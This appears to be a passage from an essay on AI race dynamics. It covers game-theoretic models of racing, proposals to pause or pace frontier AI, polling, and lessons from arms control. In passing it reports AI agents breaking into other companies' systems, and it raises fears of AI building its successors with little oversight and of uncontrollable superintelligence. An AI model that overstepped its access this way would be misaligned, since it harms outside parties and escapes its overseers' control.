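Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) explain the mechanism with a model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is high, capability matters more than skipping precautions.

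Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to it, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

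*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, they choose complete safety. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams would choose complete safety, while five teams would choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that discovers it is weak will take risks to compensate. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. When the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. This stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety has fallen to Δ/*e*, so a leader who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. The model's formulas give these results for *µ* = 2:

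| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals usually raise the chance of disaster, but they can lower it if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

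Nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for real companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model also assumes a single winner, whereas AI companies sell competing products for years and can lose customers by being careless. It leaves out bargaining too, though Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities could prevent the trust that an agreement needs. To agree on precautions, teams have to be able to check each other's, even if they learn something about each other's capabilities by doing so.

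### Why both sides hurry

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), reduces the problem to two players, which could be companies or countries. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B is cautious | B hurries |
|---|---:|---:|
| A is cautious | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
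| A hurries | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 points by hurrying and 3 by being cautious. If B hurries, A gets 2 by hurrying and 0 by being cautious. A therefore hurries whatever B does, and B does the same for the same reasons. Each gets 2, though both would have preferred 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be cautious doesn't solve it, because each player gains by breaking the promise. A reliable penalty of 3 points for hurrying would solve it, because caution would then be the better choice whatever the other player did.

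Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this table describes how supporters of racing see the world, and they dispute its numbers. A race leaves less time to prevent accidents and wars, so they lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides hurry. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, who might steal the winning model or sabotage the data centre, so they lower the payoff from 4 to 3 for a side that hurries alone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

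Even with the new numbers, a country with any doubt that its rival will be cautious would still race. Against a cautious rival, A now gets 3 whether it hurries or not, but against a rival that hurries, it still gets 1 by hurrying and 0 by being cautious.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better argument is that racing affects what the rival does. Suppose B is certain to race if A does, which gives A a payoff of 1. If A holds back and B races with probability *q*, A can expect 3 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 1 whenever *q* is below two-thirds. So A should hold back if doing so creates more than a one-in-three chance that B will hold back too. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they point out that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, and that if a race made extinction likely enough, racing would be a mistake even against such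 a rival.

### Slow down together, or win?

The people who want to win the race start from the same premise. They argue that if AI will soon let one country dominate the others, and an authoritarian government might get there first, a democracy that slows down is taking a terrible risk. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to make its AI safe, while a country that is only just ahead can't. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports him on this point, because the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, so doubling the lead doubles the precautions, up to complete safety.

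Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that races could lose, provoke a war, or build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that nobody can control. They also object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to let the United States pull ahead without attacking, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. The government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. This last objection seems the most serious, because the leader in the model always uses its whole lead for precautions, while a real government could use it to get further ahead.

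Supporters of faster AI development also say that safety researchers need advanced AI, both to study and to use in their work, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Technical research also can't do much about some dangers, such as a rival starting a war because it fears being left behind.

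In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rate an American national project to win the race as a high risk for both loss of control and war, and a worldwide halt as a low risk for both. These ratings are their own judgements. They concede that a halt would be hard to arrange and might have to last decades. For now, they want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the monitoring and legal powers needed to stop frontier AI development. Someone who opposes a halt today could still support that.

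A third policy based on the same fears is for countries to threaten to sabotage any rival that gets too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might provide extra time, but only while advanced AI requires large data centres that a rival can find. If those data centres became secure against hackers, countries would have to threaten missile strikes instead.

Some cooperation doesn't require an agreement. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on how to control AI for the same reason.

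### Can talk of a race start one?

In the two-player game, a country that wrongly believes its rival is racing has a reason to race, which gives its rival a reason to race too. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race between governments had started, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. Rendall and colleagues were also doubtful in 2026, pointing out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They would not expect this from a country determined to beat China.

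They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI competition, as finding that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, but it is also useful to them. OpenAI, for instance, has argued that certain rules, including some on copyrighted training data, would hurt America's chances against China. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme to develop AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project.

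There is no direct evidence that the argument about an AI race has changed China's plans, and a secret Chinese programme would be hard to detect. The commercial race between American companies is much easier to see. Anyone who calls for a joint slowdown also has to tell people that a race is under way, which may convince some of them that their side needs to win it.

### From a pause to a request for brakes

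In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It warned of an "out-of-control race". No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

The institute's next statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and politicians from the left and the right. No government has adopted such a ban.

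In 2026 the companies themselves began to ask for help. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in June the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, and that the company feared AI might soon build its successors with little human oversight.

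On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports it, counted 1,224 signatures. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's co-founders among those who signed. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials.

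The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps explain why so many people signed. People who want to stop soon and people who hope never to stop can both want the ability to stop. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree among themselves. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made a stronger request, calling on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

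### Amodei's plan

Later that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the employees' letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace together, and that the United States cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

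This plan combines both policies people derive from the race. Export controls hold China back, and American companies can then use some of their lead to be careful, much as Aschenbrenner suggested. But the plan also relies on China to cooperate with a country that is deliberately slowing it down.

Altman and Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the guidance of a company that was winning the race and preparing to go public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) also didn't want to leave the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI, though he thought President Trump foolish for saying that none were needed.

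On 30 November Amodei (2026) followed with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, powers to control the pace of frontier AI, and a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

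Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself.

The charge is plausible for compulsory testing and resident evaluators, because a large company can afford them more easily than a small one. It is less plausible for the speed limit, which would probably hold back the company with the strongest model most, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. The chance that Anthropic might benefit is a good reason for Congress to get its advice from people who don't work for an AI company, but even a real benefit wouldn't show that the rules are unnecessary.

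### What has actually slowed down

| Proposal | Who supported it | Slowdown that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (March 2023) | Researchers, Musk | None announced |
| Ban on superintelligence (October 2025) | More than 50,000 signatories | None announced |
| Tools for slowing down (July 2026) | 1,224 employees, OpenAI, Anthropic | None requested |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies | None required |
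| Amodei's plan (November 2026) | Anthropic | Two delays at Anthropic |

Of everything on the list, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closest to an international agreement. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so companies can't take the agreement as assurance that their main rivals will be careful.

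Anthropic has delayed some of its work, but not by much. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic also released a new model, Fable 5.2, between his two essays.

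Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the delays to cost it much. The model of Armstrong and colleagues would predict this for a company far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. The rise also suggests that the leading companies could slow down a little by themselves, despite the July letter's claims about competitive pressure. A delay of several months would be a much harder test of this.

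Other interruptions in 2026 had different causes. OpenAI briefly paused training in July because its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June and asked OpenAI to limit another because it was worried about hacking. The government has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei says that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The hotline and the accord could make a later agreement easier to reach, but neither slows AI development.

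The argument that America must win the AI race has influenced policy more than the argument for slowing it. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and promises to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". The one deliberate attempt by a government to slow AI development because of a race is America's export controls, which are meant to slow China and have made it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips.

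### What the public says

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of adults said the pace was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said it was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll that found 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Future of Life Institute's own polling in 2025 found that 64% agreed with its call for a ban on superintelligence and 5% supported the status quo.

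These answers don't show how many people would accept a slowdown if China didn't slow down too. Talk of a Chinese lead might raise support for faster development, as talk of rivals raised support for autonomous weapons in Michael Horowitz's experiments. People can also think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs, without having a view on the AI race.

Public concern may have more effect on the next Congress. According to Parekh, Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. But they would probably need President Trump's signature to pass a law on the pace of AI, and in September he said the country needed only a smart president to keep AI under control.

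## Why do the two kinds of argument fare differently?

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps took effect about nine months after it was proposed, while more than three years of warnings about an AI race have led to a few weeks of delay at one company. Political scientists and psychologists have proposed several reasons why governments might respond to injured people and ignore systemic dangers, but none of them fits all the cases.

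### Bodily harm

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that international campaigns are most likely to succeed when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people, and when a short, clear chain of causes links the harm to someone the public can blame. Landmines fit this description much better than an arms race does, because many decisions in several countries come between a new missile and anyone's death.

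Keck and Sikkink draw part of their evidence from the international women's movement. According to notes on the book at adambrown.info, campaigns about suffrage, discrimination and female circumcision had drawn limited attention. The movement's networks grew rapidly once activists focused on violence against women and presented it as a human rights violation. Keck and Sikkink suggest that people in all cultures may care instinctively about bodily harm. But circumcision is bodily harm too, often to young girls, so the comparison shows at least as clearly that how activists describe a harm matters.

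Charli Carpenter, who studies how campaigners choose their causes, raises another difficulty in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* by asking why humanitarian groups set out to ban autonomous weapons, which barely existed, rather than depleted uranium munitions, which were said to be harming thousands of people in war zones. A small group of experts had warned about autonomous weapons since 2004, but almost every advocacy group had ignored them. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report, and within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter called the presence or absence of Human Rights Watch and the ICRC the most important variable in explaining which weapons campaigns become prominent. However, a prominent campaign can still fail, and these organisations may prefer causes they expect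 to win.

Keck and Sikkink's theory explains the landmine campaign better than it explains the ban on blinding lasers, since those weapons had no victims yet and would mostly have injured soldiers. It also can't explain why navies went on sinking merchant ships without warning, since the causal chain from torpedo to drowned passenger was as short as any.

### One victim or many

A related idea in psychology is that people do more for one victim they can picture than for many they can't. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports a well-known experiment in which people received $5 and could donate some of it to a charity. Those who read about a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about millions of hungry people.

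Later research found a much smaller effect. *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), a review that combined 41 studies, put the average correlation at 0.05, or a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. If you picked one person who had seen an identified victim and one who had not, the first would be more generous about 53% of the time. The effect seemed reliable mainly in certain appeals, such as a request for money with a photograph of a poor child who was not to blame for the problem.

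Even 0.05 may be too high, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman corrected for this and got an estimate of 0.002. They also repeated the 2007 experiment and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this as a failure to replicate. Another team asked 1,835 Americans about donating to one sick child or to eight, with or without names and pictures. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details affected how much people offered.

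Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* warns that the correction method averages several models, one of which assumes there is no effect. This pulls the estimate towards zero, so a result near zero doesn't prove the true effect is that small. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the failed replications. By contrast, *Helping one or helping many?*, a review of 95 samples totalling 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims tend to receive less help.

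A single image can have an effect outside the laboratory. After newspapers printed a photograph of a drowned Syrian boy in 2015, people who had ignored the war's rising death toll suddenly gave money to refugees. But their interest faded within weeks, and a treaty usually takes years.

The cases are mixed as well. One girl's experience helped start the Take It Down Act, but the public also demanded a nuclear test ban even though nobody could name most of the victims of fallout.

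### Who has to give something up

A country can on its own ban fake nudes or landmines, but a limit meant to slow a race usually needs the main rivals to agree. This difference would remain even if everyone cared as much about harm reported in statistics as about harm shown in photographs.

But a country may also abandon a rule it adopted without its rivals. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that the states that recently left the Mine Ban Treaty all cited national security. One of them, Lithuania, also left the treaty banning cluster munitions.

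The clinic interviewed 14 campaigners for its guide and concluded that humanitarian arguments alone may not persuade policymakers. It suggests also arguing that limits on weapons reduce the risk of escalation and keep the weapons out of enemies' arsenals. The clinic is therefore advising a movement that became known for individual-harm arguments to use systemic ones too.

Some systemic arguments also support steps a country can take alone, as Meselson's argument against germ weapons did. Export controls don't require the rival's consent either. The need for agreement comes mainly from arguments about racing.

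How much civilians would have to give up also matters. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so governments that want to limit an arms competition may have to give up something valuable to civilians. A landmine ban takes away little that civilians use, but a limit on the most capable AI models could affect hospitals and software companies.

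### Inspectors who learn too much

The world spends more than 2% of its economic output on armed forces. Rivals could save much of this money by agreeing to stay at the same relative strength with fewer weapons, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019) think this is incomplete, because a country could let in enough inspectors to prove that it was not cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they argue that countries refuse because the inspectors would also learn military secrets.

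Their model can be simplified as follows. Country B has promised not to arm, and country A is watching. In each period, a secret weapons programme would succeed with probability *p*. If it didn't, A would notice it with probability *d*. Either way, B would lose the benefits of the agreement, worth *S*. The new weapons would be worth *G* to B, and the programme would cost *k*. Leaving aside the discount for waiting, B keeps its promise if

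[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose *p* is 20%, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. The expected gain is 7 and the expected loss is 2 + 8*d*, so A must have at least a 62.5% chance of noticing.

If spies and satellites can catch at least 62.5% of cheating, the two countries don't need inspectors. Otherwise B has to open its bases and factories, which may show A where B is weak. Suppose A would rather attack than keep the agreement once its inspectors saw enough to catch 80% of cheating. Inspections that catch between 62.5% and 80% would then satisfy both countries. If A would already prefer to attack at 50%, no agreement is possible.

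Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. A British minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have made Britain's promise to defend France less believable.

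During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks later succeeded because satellites had become good enough to count missile silos. Mobile missiles were harder to find. The United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The two sides banned medium-range missiles in 1987 after negotiators found a less revealing way to check compliance. For example, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without showing the design of the permitted ones.

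Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as an example. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that had hidden the programmes. That office also guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, so inspections could have put him in danger. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without this conflict between proving disarmament and protecting Saddam. That is a strong claim, because it assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied a government that also wanted Saddam gone.

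The theory fits the test ban very well, since Khrushchev feared what inspectors would discover. It also fits the ABM Treaty, which satellites could verify. The ban on biological weapons is harder to explain, because governments agreed to it without inspections even though germ programmes are easy to hide. Perhaps American officials accepted this because they saw little to gain from the weapons. The theory explains less about landmines, which a country can usefully give up even if others cheat.

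In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that changes inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make an agreement possible by creating uncertainty about what a rival will do next. That could help explain why two countries reach a deal in one year but not another, which the type of weapon alone can't explain.

A similar problem could arise with AI. An inspector who can confirm that a company is not training a forbidden model may also learn how it builds its permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that reports only whether the rules are being followed, but both sides would have to trust it.

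### How people respond to warnings about AI

Some critics think talk of human extinction distracts the public from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI catastrophes, others about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. They all then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

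Headlines about AI catastrophe led people to rate AI's ability to cause one about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The next experiment found no drop. People generally thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes but would matter about as much if they happened.

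In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which warnings would make people act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages on six themes and showed four at a time to each of 1,063 Americans, who picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about human extinction did worst overall. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced.

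Nuclear war seems to be a counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* frightened many Americans. Defenders of the explanation reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many viewers remembered the Second World War.

Their results should be treated with some caution. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than contacting a politician. In their focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The method only ranks messages against each other, so a message that comes last may still persuade people. Opinion may also have changed since the survey in October 2025.

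Neither study compared individual harm with systemic effects. Jobs were the most effective theme, even though mass unemployment is a systemic effect that no single use of AI explains. Misinformation, one of Hoes and Gilardi's present harms, is also partly systemic. The experiments therefore suggest that people respond to dangers that feel close to their own lives, whether the harm is individual or systemic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of an audience at Harvard, also points out that there is little research on how people respond to a full argument instead of a headline.

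### Why a general rule is hard to prove

Even a large difference in success rates can be due to chance when there are few campaigns. Suppose four of five campaigns that argued from individual harm won, compared with two of five that argued from systemic effects. If the type of argument made no difference and six of the ten campaigns were going to win anyway, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of individual harm about 26% of the time.

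More cases would not be enough to show whether the argument affects the outcome if the two kinds of campaign had different targets. In an invented set of 100 campaigns, the argument has no effect, but campaigns against technologies of low military or commercial value win 80% of the time and campaigns against valuable ones win 20%.

| Main argument | Wins against low-value technologies | Wins against high-value technologies | All wins |
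|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Individual harm | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Systemic effects | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Individual-harm arguments seem to do twice as well, but only because campaigners used them more often against things that few powerful people wanted to keep. Something similar probably happens in reality. Rivals race to build a technology only if they think it is valuable, so arguments about racing nearly always face strong opposition. Scharre and Lamberth's emphasis on military value is consistent with this explanation.

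Campaigners also choose arguments to suit their audience. Before 2012, opponents of autonomous weapons used many arguments. Carpenter observed that Human Rights Watch's report concentrated on the danger to civilians, the argument most likely to appeal to armed forces and experts in the laws of war. If campaigners tend to pick individual-harm arguments when they expect them to work, those arguments will have a good record even if they persuade only people who were already sympathetic.

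Officials have mixed motives too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability, and advantage over the other side. It finds that policymakers usually pursue several at once, as the Nixon administration did with the ABM Treaty. The treaty's preamble describes an arms race, but some officials who supported it may have cared more about holding back the Soviet Union.

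Finally, the result depends on what counts as success. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 to ask CCW members to complete their discussions of autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". The Harvard guide tells campaigners to treat each such step as an accomplishment. Someone who counts only binding treaties would say the campaign has achieved nothing yet.

### How to separate the explanations

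A better study would start with a list of proposed restrictions, such as every proposal a government made to an international body after 1900 to limit a weapon or technology, including the many that failed. Researchers would then record the same facts about each one.

| What to record | Explanation it tests | What would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How directly the act injures vulnerable people | Bodily harm | Direct injuries win more often among equally valuable technologies |
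| Whether campaigners named or pictured victims | Identified victims | Pictures help even when the harm is the same |
| Whether the rule works if rivals ignore it | Narrow sacrifice | Systemic rules that one country can adopt alone do as well as individual-harm rules |
| Whether outsiders can detect cheating, and what inspectors would learn | Openness against security | Rules fail mostly when they need inspections that reveal secrets |
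| Spending on the technology, and available substitutes | Military or commercial value | The other differences mostly disappear among equally valuable technologies |

Researchers would have to measure value from budgets and plans written before the campaign, to avoid hindsight bias. They would also need to record the public argument separately from the one in officials' private papers. They should measure several outcomes, including whether the rule passed, how much of the activity it covered, whether the main users joined, and whether it was still in force ten years later. Ideally, the people who classify the arguments wouldn't know the outcome, though this is hard to arrange for a case as famous as the landmine treaty.

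The most useful cases would be those where the explanations predict different outcomes. Battleships and submarines were both valuable to navies between the wars. The limit on battleships, which rested on a systemic argument, held for years, while the rule protecting merchant crews from submarines, which rested on harm in each use, collapsed. This counts against the idea that arguments from harm in each use always fare better, but the comparison is imperfect because the battleship limit applied in peacetime and the submarine rule was tested in war.

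History may not provide enough cases for a statistical answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 40%, researchers would need nearly 100 campaigns of each kind, and more if they also wanted to compare technologies of similar value. The campaigns would also have to be independent, but the campaign against autonomous weapons copied the one against landmines. Private records of individual decisions may therefore be more informative than a larger count. For example, classifying the public arguments about toxin weapons would not have revealed that Nixon may have cared only about his credibility.
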